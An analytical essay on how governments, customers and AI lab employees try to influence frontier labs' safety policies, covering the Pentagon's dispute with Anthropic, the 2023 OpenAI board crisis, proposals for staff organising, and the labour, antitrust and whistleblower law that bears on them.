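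Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude to run fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, or to carry out mass surveillance of people in the United States. The Pentagon wanted "unfettered access to Claude across all lawful purposes", according to CNBC reporting quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Officials argued that the law, not a private supplier, should decide what the military may do with its tools. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible.

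The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and Anthropic refused. That day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, and OpenAI agreed to supply the military instead. The Pentagon had an agreed substitute within hours, but it kept using Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, which began the next day. It gave itself until 30 September to end all its work with Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The Pentagon expected to need seven months to leave, even though it had its own engineers and an order from the president.

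The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which went further than an ordinary refusal to buy, such as cancelling the contract. It normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The label allows the Pentagon to stop contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for the military. When Hegseth announced it, he claimed that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, but the formal orders were much narrower. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are military contractors, so the ban he described would have threatened Anthropic's computing power as well as half its sales.

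### Two laws and two rulings

On 3 March Hegseth issued the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. It won the first case on 27 August, when Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin permanently blocked that designation. The law behind it concerns the risk that an "adversary" will tamper with a military system, and she found that Anthropic was not an adversary.

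The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers tampering by "any person". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. The majority decided a supplier could be a risk without intending harm, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too.

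The evidence of danger was modest. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a mission. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates.

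Nearly every AI supplier trains and updates its own models, so the Pentagon could try the same argument on any lab whose rules it dislikes. The ruling may let the government use the law against American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operations, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. A lab that writes a limit into a military contract now risks losing the contract and being barred from other contractors' military work.

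Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has overturned three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation stands. Contractors have to remove Claude from military work only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, but some may drop it earlier to avoid trouble.

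### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so the direct loss was small. Anthropic says it has also missed out on billions of dollars of other business, but no court has tested that figure, and a company suing over a designation has reason to give a high estimate of its losses.

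Anthropic's sales show little sign of a crisis. They grew by 145% in the second quarter, immediately after the designation, and by another 47% in the third, to $16.96 billion, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported. The slower growth in the third quarter could reflect price cuts and cheap open models as easily as the dispute. The appeals court ruled only five days before that quarter ended, so any damage from its decision would mostly appear later. Even if Anthropic lost $2 billion, that would be about 6% of its nine-month sales, and the dispute also brought it new subscribers who approved of its refusal.

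On 20 November, after Anthropic's shares had begun trading, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on CNBC that the company was still a supply chain risk and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic describes two much narrower limits, so the two sides evidently disagree about what its terms forbid. The shares were down about 10% before the market opened that morning, but they had already been falling the day before, so the interview can't explain the whole drop.

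Anthropic had kept both limits as of late November. The largest buyer it had ever refused had failed to change its policy in nine months, despite having powers that no company has. This precedent is discouraging for commercial customers who want to change a lab's policy in either direction, though Anthropic may be unusual. Its founders hold the controlling vote and had staked the company's reputation on these limits. A lab with weaker convictions, or one that earned a fifth of its revenue from the military, might have given way within a week. Other labs have also seen the consequences of refusing, and some may loosen their terms before anyone asks.

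### Pressure from staff and students

People who use AI at work can put pressure on their employer, which may care about them more than any lab would. The most successful example is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. About 11,500 film and television writers stopped work for 148 days over pay and other issues, including AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio can't require a writer to use AI, and must tell a writer if any material it gives them came from AI. It also can't treat chatbot text as a writer's source material, which would have let it pay the writer less for a "rewrite". Writers may choose to use AI if the studio agrees.

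The writers' contract limited what the studios, as customers, could do with AI. It didn't change any lab's safety policy, and the writers asked nothing of OpenAI. They could win these limits because the studios had the power to grant them and were losing productions every week. A union could bargain in the same way for a say in which AI supplier its employer chooses, but it would have to be willing to give up something else in the negotiations.

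German employees also have legal leverage, because an employer there needs the agreement of its works council, which the staff elect, before it introduces software capable of monitoring them. But in January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the company couldn't see what they did in those accounts.

Universities are promising targets because they buy for many people and often have to publish their contracts. In early 2025, California State University agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months for a version of ChatGPT for some 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. Faculty members objected that administrators hadn't consulted them and were spending the money while cutting courses and jobs. The deal costs less than $2 per person per month, but the yearly total would pay for about 47,000 individual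 subscriptions at $20 a month.

In June 2025 academics in the Netherlands published an open letter that asked their universities to keep AI products out of their software and reconsider their financial ties with AI companies. The petition at the University of Edinburgh asked the university only to cancel one contract. Administrators can more easily grant a request like that, particularly if it reaches them before they decide whether to renew. Campaigners who first find out the renewal date and notice period can avoid spending months demanding something the contract rules out.

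If the university cancelled, OpenAI would probably lose more than the fee, because students who learn to work with ChatGPT may ask for it in their first job. For the same reason, OpenAI might cut its price to keep the university, which would not address the staff's objections.

### When competing firms refuse together

A hundred companies that leave an AI supplier together have more influence than one, but in the United States they may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A bank can drop an AI supplier for any reason, but if five competing banks agree to drop it until it changes its policy, lawyers call this a group boycott. Courts have ruled some group boycotts illegal without considering whether they had any benefits. In 1998 the Supreme Court limited this automatic ruling to agreements between direct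 competitors. For other agreements, judges weigh the effects on competition, which can still take years of expensive litigation.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1990 it ruled against about 100 lawyers in Washington who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that higher fees would improve representation, but they also stood to gain from them. Companies that boycott an AI lab over safety would have a stronger case if they gained nothing from it, but a court could still find that they had agreed to restrict competition.

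Consumers have much more freedom. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. People who cancel ChatGPT together for political reasons are in a similar position.

Recent advertising cases show that the threat of legal action can be enough to deter organised boycotts. In August 2024 Elon Musk's company X sued an advertisers' federation and several of its members, alleging that they had organised an advertising boycott through a group that set standards for where advertisements should appear. The federation closed the group within days, saying that the lawsuit had drained its resources. In June 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that Omnicom not agree with others to steer advertising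 away from publishers because of their political views. Individual clients could still choose where to advertise.

The same distinction would apply to firms that buy AI. A campaigner can write to fifty of them and publish the reasons for leaving a supplier, and each firm can decide for itself. Collecting promises from competitors to leave once enough others have signed is much riskier. Such a conditional pledge is a natural answer to free-riding, since no firm has to leave first, but between competitors it may be the kind of agreement that the law forbids.

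Labs face a similar risk when they refuse a customer. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to stand with Anthropic against the Pentagon's demands. The employees could safely ask for that, but if the three companies had formally agreed to refuse the same terms, the government could have accused them of a group boycott. The government would have been both the customer they refused and the authority deciding whether to prosecute.

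## Estimating how much leverage employees have

Employees of an AI lab have a form of leverage that customers lack, because they can withhold the work that goes into the next model. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together and got their dismissed chief executive back within five days. This was probably the biggest concession that customers or workers have won from a frontier lab, and it removed directors whose job was to restrain the company.

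### What makes an employee hard to do without

How much a lab loses when employees stop work depends first on how hard they are to replace. Few people have run very large training jobs, and those who have know which faults to expect and which results to distrust. A lab can replace most of its other programmers in weeks.

Employees' leverage grows faster than the number who stop work. If one member of a team stops, the others cover and can train a newcomer, but nobody is left to do either if the whole team stops.

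How soon a strike affects a lab depends heavily on which employees stop working. Customers could notice within hours if the engineers who keep ChatGPT running stopped, but a lab might be able to replace a researcher on next year's model before the absence had any noticeable effect. Safety testers can delay a launch by refusing to run their tests if the lab's rules require those tests first, but otherwise their absence makes it easier for the lab to launch.

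A job offer from a rival gives employees more leverage because they lose less by leaving and the lab would lose know-how to a competitor.

Unvested shares reduce employees' leverage. Labs pay staff partly in shares that become theirs over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. But employees who have already sold some of their shares can better afford to leave. More than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to Particle.news, an average of about $11 million each.

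### A dozen researchers refuse one project

Suppose a lab loses $300 million in sales for every month its next model is late. It plans to train the model with a method that makes the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. The twelve researchers who know the method best refuse to work on it until outsiders have reviewed it, though they continue their other work. The review would take a month and cost $20 million, so agreeing to it would cost the lab $320 million.

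The losses from refusing rest on these invented assumptions:

- The lab needs four months to find and train replacements.
- The project runs at half speed until then, so it finishes two months late.
- Each replacement costs $10 million.
- If only three researchers refuse, the other nine cover most of their work and the project loses about a week.
- If the lab fires all twelve and a rival hires them, the rival catches up sooner and takes another $300 million in sales.

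| What happens | Lost sales | Replacements | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve refuse | $600m | $120m | $720m |
| Three refuse | $75m | $30m | $105m |
| Twelve refuse, but the lab replaces them in one month | $150m | $120m | $270m |
| The lab fires all twelve and a rival hires them | $900m | $120m | $1,020m |

The lab should agree to the review if all twelve researchers refuse and it can't replace them quickly. It should reject the same demand from only three of them, even though each researcher is equally skilled in both cases.

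The lab also has to guess whether the twelve will hold out. If they will either refuse for the full four months or give in at once, at no cost to the lab, it should reject their demand whenever it puts the chance of a full refusal below 44%. Each researcher has to make a similar guess about how the lab will respond. A researcher with $20 million in unvested shares who sees a 10% chance of dismissal expects to lose $2 million by refusing, or much less if a rival would replace the shares.

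Even if all twelve employees refused together, they could not win an expensive demand. Delaying the model by three months, at $300 million a month, would cost the lab $900 million, which is more than their refusal would cost it.

### Five days at OpenAI

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Under the company's charter, its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" (Fortune, 2023), so investors could not give the directors orders. The independent directors held no shares in the company (OpenAI, 2023).

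On Friday 17 November four directors voted unanimously to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave few details. In a report written for the other three, Ilya Sutskever, a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, had accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AI safely, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered Sutskever's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

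The board also removed Greg Brockman as its chair. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed. By Saturday, lawyers for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, were preparing a new company that could employ anyone who left. Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the board named Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman.

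On Monday the staff published a letter demanding that the board bring back Altman and Brockman, appoint new independent directors, and resign. Otherwise the signatories "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They complained that the board had never given written evidence for its allegations. About 500 people had signed when the letter appeared, and eventually 745 of roughly 770 employees did. The signatories included Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive on Friday.

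The board gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned with a new three-member board that kept only Adam D'Angelo from the old one. In a message to staff published by OpenAI, Altman wrote that the company had lost no employees or customers.

### Why the threat worked

The employees' threat to leave was believable mainly because of Microsoft's offer. According to CBS News, the letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Employees could therefore leave without looking for work or splitting up their teams. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that hiring them was estimated to cost nearly $25 billion, The American Bazaar reported. That is about $32 million per person for 770 people.

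The offer also changed what the board could achieve by holding firm. According to Fortune (2023), Helen Toner, a board member, had argued that even the company's destruction might be consistent with its mission of making AI benefit humanity. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would continue much the same research at a company without that mission. Toner later testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

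About 97% of staff signed the letter, and the board couldn't keep the company running with only the rest. Some employees may have signed because, once most colleagues had done so and Altman looked likely to return, a missing name would have stood out. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman, and some told Business Insider that they had felt pressured to sign.

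The staff stood to gain a lot of money too. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) considered the deal very unlikely to happen unless Altman came back. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force* estimates that an engineer with two years at the company had roughly $8 million of shares to sell. Unvested shares usually discourage employees from threatening to leave, but here employees were threatening to leave to save their shares. The sale went ahead after Altman returned.

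The OpenAI employees' threat to leave for Microsoft may have been partly a bluff. Most of them didn't want to work there, according to a Business Insider report summarised by Wccftech. But the board could not know how many would leave, and it could have lost the whole company if it guessed wrong. Sutskever said he changed sides to try to save OpenAI from destruction.

### What the victory did to oversight

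The staff had defeated the only body with the power to dismiss OpenAI's management for reasons other than profit. Nadella vetted candidates for the new board and testified that he proposed "mostly general business leaders" because safety had not seemed to be the problem. Toner, by contrast, was an AI policy researcher. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company soon disbanded the team that worked on controlling much more powerful AI. It might have done so under the old directors too, but after November 2023 any director considering dismissing Altman knew that the staff could get the decision reversed.

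Signing the letter was not a vote against safety, since most employees had no idea what was in Sutskever's report and their leaders presented them with a choice between Altman's return and the company's collapse. The board might have kept more of their support if it had explained itself or waited until the share sale was over. Still, lab employees' strongest collective action protected their employer's growth and their own wealth, which counts against the hope that they will restrain AI firms.

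The OpenAI employees' letter is also a poor guide to how a lab's management would respond to a safety demand. Altman, the senior managers and the investors all wanted what the letter asked for, and only four directors stood in the way. The company's leaders and investors would oppose researchers who asked for a slower release, and no investor is likely to offer those researchers $25 billion to leave.

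### Scott Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued that employees worried about safety should organise. They wouldn't need an official union, because an informal group with a name and a few members could make demands and plan joint refusals. A group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff had already begun to help. The law protects employees from dismissal for some such action, but Alexander's argument relies mainly on the scarcity of good researchers. He says they are worth tens of millions of dollars each, and that a lab that fired a dozen of them would lose their work and make national news.

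Alexander then addresses the usual excuse for not slowing down, that a rival would go ahead anyway. The example is a looped transformer, a model that runs its computation through the same layers repeatedly, so that more of its reasoning happens in internal numbers and less in text that people can read. If OpenAI's managers ordered staff to build one because Anthropic otherwise would, the staff could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if given the same order. If both groups would refuse, neither company would have to worry about the other building one. A pact between the companies themselves would be more likely to break antitrust law, although Alexander admits that one between employees could be legally doubtful too.

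Organised staff could also hold labs to their promises. Labs struggle to make believable commitments because nobody inside can punish them for breaking one. In the autumn of 2026, for example, labs promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. A staff group could demand a deadline and put pressure on their lab if it missed it. Alexander thinks this would help even well-meaning executives, since outsiders would have more reason to believe them.

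### How many colleagues would join

The argument that scarcity gives employees leverage holds for a dozen irreplaceable people who agree with each other. But the employees who worry most about safety may not be the hardest to replace, and the most valuable researchers are often managers with large shareholdings. A commenter on *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?*, a discussion among effective altruists, doubted that workers would care as much about safety as management does.

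By September 2026 the concern was at least widespread. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that month, employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google met in private or in encrypted chats to discuss what to do, and some urged their executives to pause development, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. The report drew on interviews with a dozen employees, who may have been more worried than most.

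Signatures are easier to count but are weaker evidence of leverage. In July, staff from several labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed. Employees don't risk their jobs by signing a statement alongside their bosses, so the signatures don't show how many would refuse an order.

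Alexander proposes starting with issues that also concern the workplace, such as the staffing of safety teams, protection for whistleblowers, or the prospect of AI taking researchers' own jobs. These would probably attract more people. They could also distract the group from its purpose, because a lab can settle a dispute about job losses with money.

Google did something like this at DeepMind, the AI lab it bought in 2014. As part of the sale, Google agreed to let an independent ethics board oversee any human-level AI the lab built. The board met once, in 2015. The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that when DeepMind's founders tried to break away in 2017, Google raised pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed.

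### Whether outside rivals fill the gap

Alexander concedes that Meta or the Chinese lab DeepSeek could still build what OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff refused to. How much this matters depends on what the staff demand. If they wanted to slow the whole field, they could do so only until the next lab caught up. If that lab were six months behind, a year's pause would delay the most capable models by at most about six months, and a lab outside the pact would then be in front.

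A pact against a hazardous design would keep more of its value, because even if DeepSeek built a model whose reasoning nobody could read, the models most American companies use would still be easier to check. Alexander also hopes that governments would turn such a pact into a rule for everyone. That is possible, but employees can't make it happen by striking.

Enforcing existing promises is the most practical part of the plan because it hardly depends on rivals. The lab has already accepted the burden of the commitment, employees can see whether the lab is keeping it, and a demand to admit the evaluators by a certain date is either met or not. This approach is weaker when executives have changed their minds about the promise itself, as Anthropic's did about pausing alone, because staff would then have to make executives do something they believe is a mistake.

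### Quitting or staying

Employees who think their lab is reckless disagree about whether to leave. Those who quit withhold all their future work and can speak more freely, though they may give up unvested shares, access to information and any say in decisions. Those who stay can refuse particular tasks, argue in meetings and help organise, but most of their work still advances the lab's models. Even safety work can do this. Training models on human ratings of their answers was partly a safety technique, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

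*Do you work at an AI lab?* is an online plea to lab employees to quit. One commenter thought AI was more likely than not to kill everyone, but still raised the standard objection that employees should stay because their replacements would be almost as good at the research and care far less about the danger.

A rough calculation shows that the objection is strong for most employees. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and one leaves. It takes three months to fill the job, and the replacement does 90% as much work. Over two years, the lab loses about five of its 24,000 person-months of work, or 0.02%. But if the person who left was one of only ten who regularly challenged unsafe decisions, and the replacement never does, the lab loses a tenth of its internal opposition.

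The estimate changes if the employee is hard to replace or if many leave together. It also leaves out publicity. Coxon's resignation led other researchers to speak publicly and members of Congress to call for investigations, which a disagreement inside Anthropic would not have done. But a resignation has this effect mainly when it is news, and the tenth in a month will get less attention than the first.

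Employees who stay often say they want to be there to raise the alarm at a critical moment, but this reason is weaker than it sounds. Labs may limit the most sensitive information to a few senior people, evidence of danger may be ambiguous, and an employee who raises the alarm too early may not get a second chance. Leaving also gets harder each year as employees gain more shares and make more friends at the company.

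A threat to quit can combine the advantages of quitting and complaining, because the lab risks losing staff if it ignores the complaint and employees lose nothing unless the lab refuses. Employees would do best to agree in advance on what would make them leave, such as the lab launching a model over its own testers' objections. Otherwise each new disappointment may look too small to resign over.

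A researcher can also stay and refuse only the work they object to. The lab may then move them to another project instead of firing them, which avoids a scandal and causes little disruption if others will take over the work. Refusal therefore puts little pressure on the lab until so many people refuse that the project is short of staff.

### Data workers

The people who label data and rate chatbots' answers also do work that labs need, but they usually have much less leverage. They mostly work for contractors, many of their tasks take little training, and a lab can move the work to another company or country.

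In 2021 and 2022 the contractor Sama employed 51 people in Nairobi to label disturbing material so that OpenAI's systems could learn to recognise it. Workers said they earned less than $2 an hour and suffered lasting psychological harm. In May 2023 about 150 people who had done contract work for ChatGPT, TikTok or Meta formed the African Content Moderators Union. Sama's work for OpenAI had ended more than a year earlier, so the former labellers could no longer put pressure on OpenAI by withholding their labour.

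American workers who rated search results and chatbot answers for Google had more success, at least for a time. They worked for a contractor, Appen, and campaigned for higher pay with the Alphabet Workers Union. In January 2023 their pay rose from as little as $10 an hour to $14 or more. A year later Google ended its contract with Appen, and the raters could do nothing to stop it. The contract had supplied about 30% of Appen's revenue. Google said it was making its use of suppliers more efficient, and there is no evidence that the pay campaign was the cause.

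The raters had asked for better pay, which a lab can grant at little cost without changing a release. Data workers with rare skills would have a better chance of influencing safety. Labs also pay doctors, lawyers and scientists to write and grade difficult problems, and these specialists would take longer to replace.

### When AI does the research

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs and doing a growing share of their research. Earlier that year, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reported that companies were rapidly automating software engineering, though AI still did poorly on average across office work. Job cuts fell hardest on people early in their careers.

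An AI model can write most of the code without doing most of the job. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in about 60% of their work. Most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. That figure is surely out of date, because the models have improved enormously since then, but people still choose many of the research questions and judge the results.

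Automation may increase some researchers' leverage for a while. If one person directs AI agents that do the work of ten programmers, the lab loses the output of eleven when that person stops, unless someone else can take over the agents. But taking over becomes easier as the agents do more, because they leave detailed records of what they tried and why. In the example of the twelve researchers, the lab conceded because it needed four months to replace them. If AI cut that to one month, refusing the review would cost the lab $270 million, less than the $320 million cost of the review itself, so the lab would refuse.

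Labs will also need fewer people, and can choose which ones to keep. Fifty employees could organise more easily than a thousand, but executives could fill such a small team with people who agree with them. The AI systems that replace the other employees may not gain the bargaining power those employees had. *Should You Honor an AI’s Picket Line?* (2026) argues that AIs would find it harder than people to gain leverage, even if a company depended on them just as much.

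Nobody knows how long researchers will keep their leverage. Alexander thinks AI could start to make them obsolete in 2027. Lovely wrote in May 2026 that AI research would not be fully automated by the end of that year, but agreed that researchers should use their power while they have it. They would be wise to use it to secure commitments that will outlast it. A lab can break a promise to consult its staff once it no longer needs them, but would find it harder to get out of a signed contract that gives outside evaluators access for five years.

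## Checking legal protection and the risk of retaliation

American law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions. It protects them much less when they act because their employer's product may endanger the public, which is the usual complaint at AI labs. An employee who reports a danger to the authorities may have separate protection, but it covers the report, not a refusal to work.

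### Protected concerted activity

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most employees of private companies the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity, and an employer may not fire people for it. In 1959 a Baltimore company fired seven workers who had walked out of its bitterly cold machine shop. The Supreme Court ruled for the workers in 1962, even though they had no union and had made no specific demand before they left.

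The Act doesn't cover supervisors, who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct other employees. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who help set company policy. An engineer with no such authority is protected, however well paid, but a researcher who runs a team may not be. Team leaders are often the hardest people for a lab to replace.

*Eastex* (1978) is the main case on how far the law protects employees who campaign on issues beyond their own workplace. A Texas paper company had stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter at its plant. The newsletter urged them to oppose an anti-union clause in the state constitution and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage, although the company already paid more than the minimum. The Supreme Court sided with the employees, because the Act also protects attempts to improve "their lot as employees" by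 political means, but it said some causes are too weakly connected to employees' interests to be protected. It didn't decide whether employees could strike over a political cause as well as hand out leaflets about it in their own time.

Employees can lose protection even during a labour dispute, as *Jefferson Standard* (1953) shows. During a contract dispute, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, distributed handbills that attacked the quality of its programmes without mentioning the dispute. The station fired ten of them, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals because it considered their conduct disloyal. Lab employees who tell the public only that a model is dangerous would be in much the same position.

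Mentioning a workplace grievance doesn't always protect workers from being fired. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise who wanted paid sick leave put up posters warning customers that a sick employee might have made their lunch. The franchise fired six of them. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the firings were legal because the posters had attacked the safety of the franchise's food.

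The closest precedent for a safety protest may be a 2004 decision by the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act. Two employees of a nursing home in New York State had called a government hotline about excessive heat. The board held that the Act didn't protect them because they had acted for the patients rather than for themselves or their colleagues.

### Scott Alexander's legal claims

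On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander supports his case for organising with several claims about the law, including that two employees are enough to qualify for protection. He is right about the number, and even one employee can qualify by trying to get colleagues to act. But the two employees in the nursing home case lost because of what they were complaining about.

He also argues that many safety demands are workplace demands too. This is true of most of his examples, such as job losses and the staffing of safety teams. In 1980 a federal appeals court protected a hospital nurse who had helped write a report criticizing conditions there, including understaffing, even though the report also concerned patient care. A demand for an outside audit of a model is a harder case, since the audit would mainly benefit the public. Alexander concedes that employees probably can't argue that a catastrophe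 would also affect their working conditions, because it would have to damage those conditions more than it damaged everything else.

The wording of a demand therefore matters. Suppose employees want their lab to delay a launch. They are more likely to be protected if they complain about workload, for example that testers have three days for work that needs three weeks. They probably have no protection if they say only that the model might help someone build a weapon. They can still strike for that reason, but the lab can fire them for it.

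Workers' legal protection also depends on how they refuse. The twelve researchers in the earlier example refused only one project, which US labour law generally treats as a partial strike. An employer may discipline people who refuse some of their tasks while drawing full pay. The researchers would have more protection if they stopped work altogether over a workplace demand. Even then, the lab could hire permanent replacements. It would have to offer the strikers jobs as vacancies arose, so Alexander isn't quite right to suggest that it could fire them.

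Employees who win a case may not get much. The labour board can order a company to take someone back and pay lost wages, minus what the person earned elsewhere, but it can't fine the company. If a researcher on $1 million a year found an equally well-paid job two months after being fired, the lab would owe about $167,000. The law is therefore least likely to deter a lab from firing researchers with valuable skills, though they are also the least likely to need its protection.

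Alexander is broadly right that antitrust law treats employees more leniently than companies. Congress began exempting ordinary union activity in 1914, and in 1941 the Supreme Court held that a union keeps this exemption as long as it pursues its own interests and doesn't combine with "non-labor groups". His proposed pact between staff at OpenAI and Anthropic might not meet these conditions. If the two chief executives had encouraged it, a court could treat it as an agreement between competitors. The pact would also concern product design rather than anyone's job. Alexander would go ahead even if its legality were doubtful, because he expects any penalty to be weak. He may be underestimating the risk, since a successful plaintiff in a private antitrust lawsuit can recover three times its losses.

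Companies may get an exemption of their own. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed by Representative Latta of Ohio, would let organisations coordinate on reducing certain AI security risks, including by delay. If it became law, labs would have less need for employees to make a pact on their behalf.

Unions that strike over politics also risk being accused of an illegal secondary boycott, which means putting pressure on businesses that aren't part of the dispute. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, and two years later the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal secondary boycott. A union at an AI lab might face the same accusation if it tried to cut off a customer because of that customer's conduct.

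### Strikes in Britain

Google DeepMind has its headquarters and much of its staff in London, where employees need a union to strike safely. A British union that calls a strike is inducing its members to break their contracts, and the employer could normally sue. The law protects the union only if it has a trade dispute, meaning one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as pay, dismissals or the allocation of work. The union must also hold a postal ballot and give notice. Employees fired for joining a lawful strike can claim unfair dismissal. Those who stop work without a union's backing have much less protection, so a spontaneous walkout by two employees would be riskier in London than in San Francisco.

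British judges have considered a protest much like the ones at AI firms. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa because its members opposed apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have created one by first asking for a contract term that excused its members from such broadcasts. In a later case in what was then Britain's highest court, Lord Cross warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding that the employer write the issue into its contracts. Parliament has since narrowed the definition of a trade dispute.

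A union at DeepMind would do better to seek a right for its members to decline certain projects than to demand that Google drop a customer, because the right to decline concerns the work that employees do. A court could still decide that the dispute was mainly political, and winning the right would achieve less, since Google could give the work to someone else.

### Who can report a danger, and to whom

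An employee can report a danger alone to someone who may be able to act on it, and keep working, so the report doesn't reduce the lab's output. Whistleblower laws protect the employee from punishment for making the report, but the lab can usually punish the same employee for then refusing to work.

California's SB 53 is the first of these laws written for frontier labs. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Its widest protection goes to "covered employees", whom Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a catastrophic danger even if the lab has broken no law.

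The table compares SB 53 with a federal bill and with the general whistleblower rules in the European Union and Britain.

| Rules | Who can report | What they can report | Whom they can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Covered employees; any employee if the lab has broken the law | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage, from one incident; breaches of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate |
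| Proposed federal Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; breaches of federal law; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| EU directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, public authorities and, as a last resort, the public |
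| British law | Employees and many contractors | Danger to anyone's health or safety; crimes and other breaches of the law | The employer, regulators and, in limited cases, the press |

SB 53 makes it easier for employees to win a retaliation lawsuit. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), an employee has to show that a report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. A judge can also temporarily halt the retaliation during the case. Large labs must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

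California's SB 53 leaves large gaps in whistleblower protection. According to the California Assembly, changes to the bill removed contractors from these protections, although labs often hire contractors to test models. It also isn't clear which employees are covered. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could include anyone who works on information security, or only the people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute also points out that a safety researcher would have to judge whether a risk might kill 51 people or only 49, though nobody can calculate it that precisely. The state can fine a lab only $10,000 for retaliating, so a lawsuit by the employee is the greater threat to the lab.

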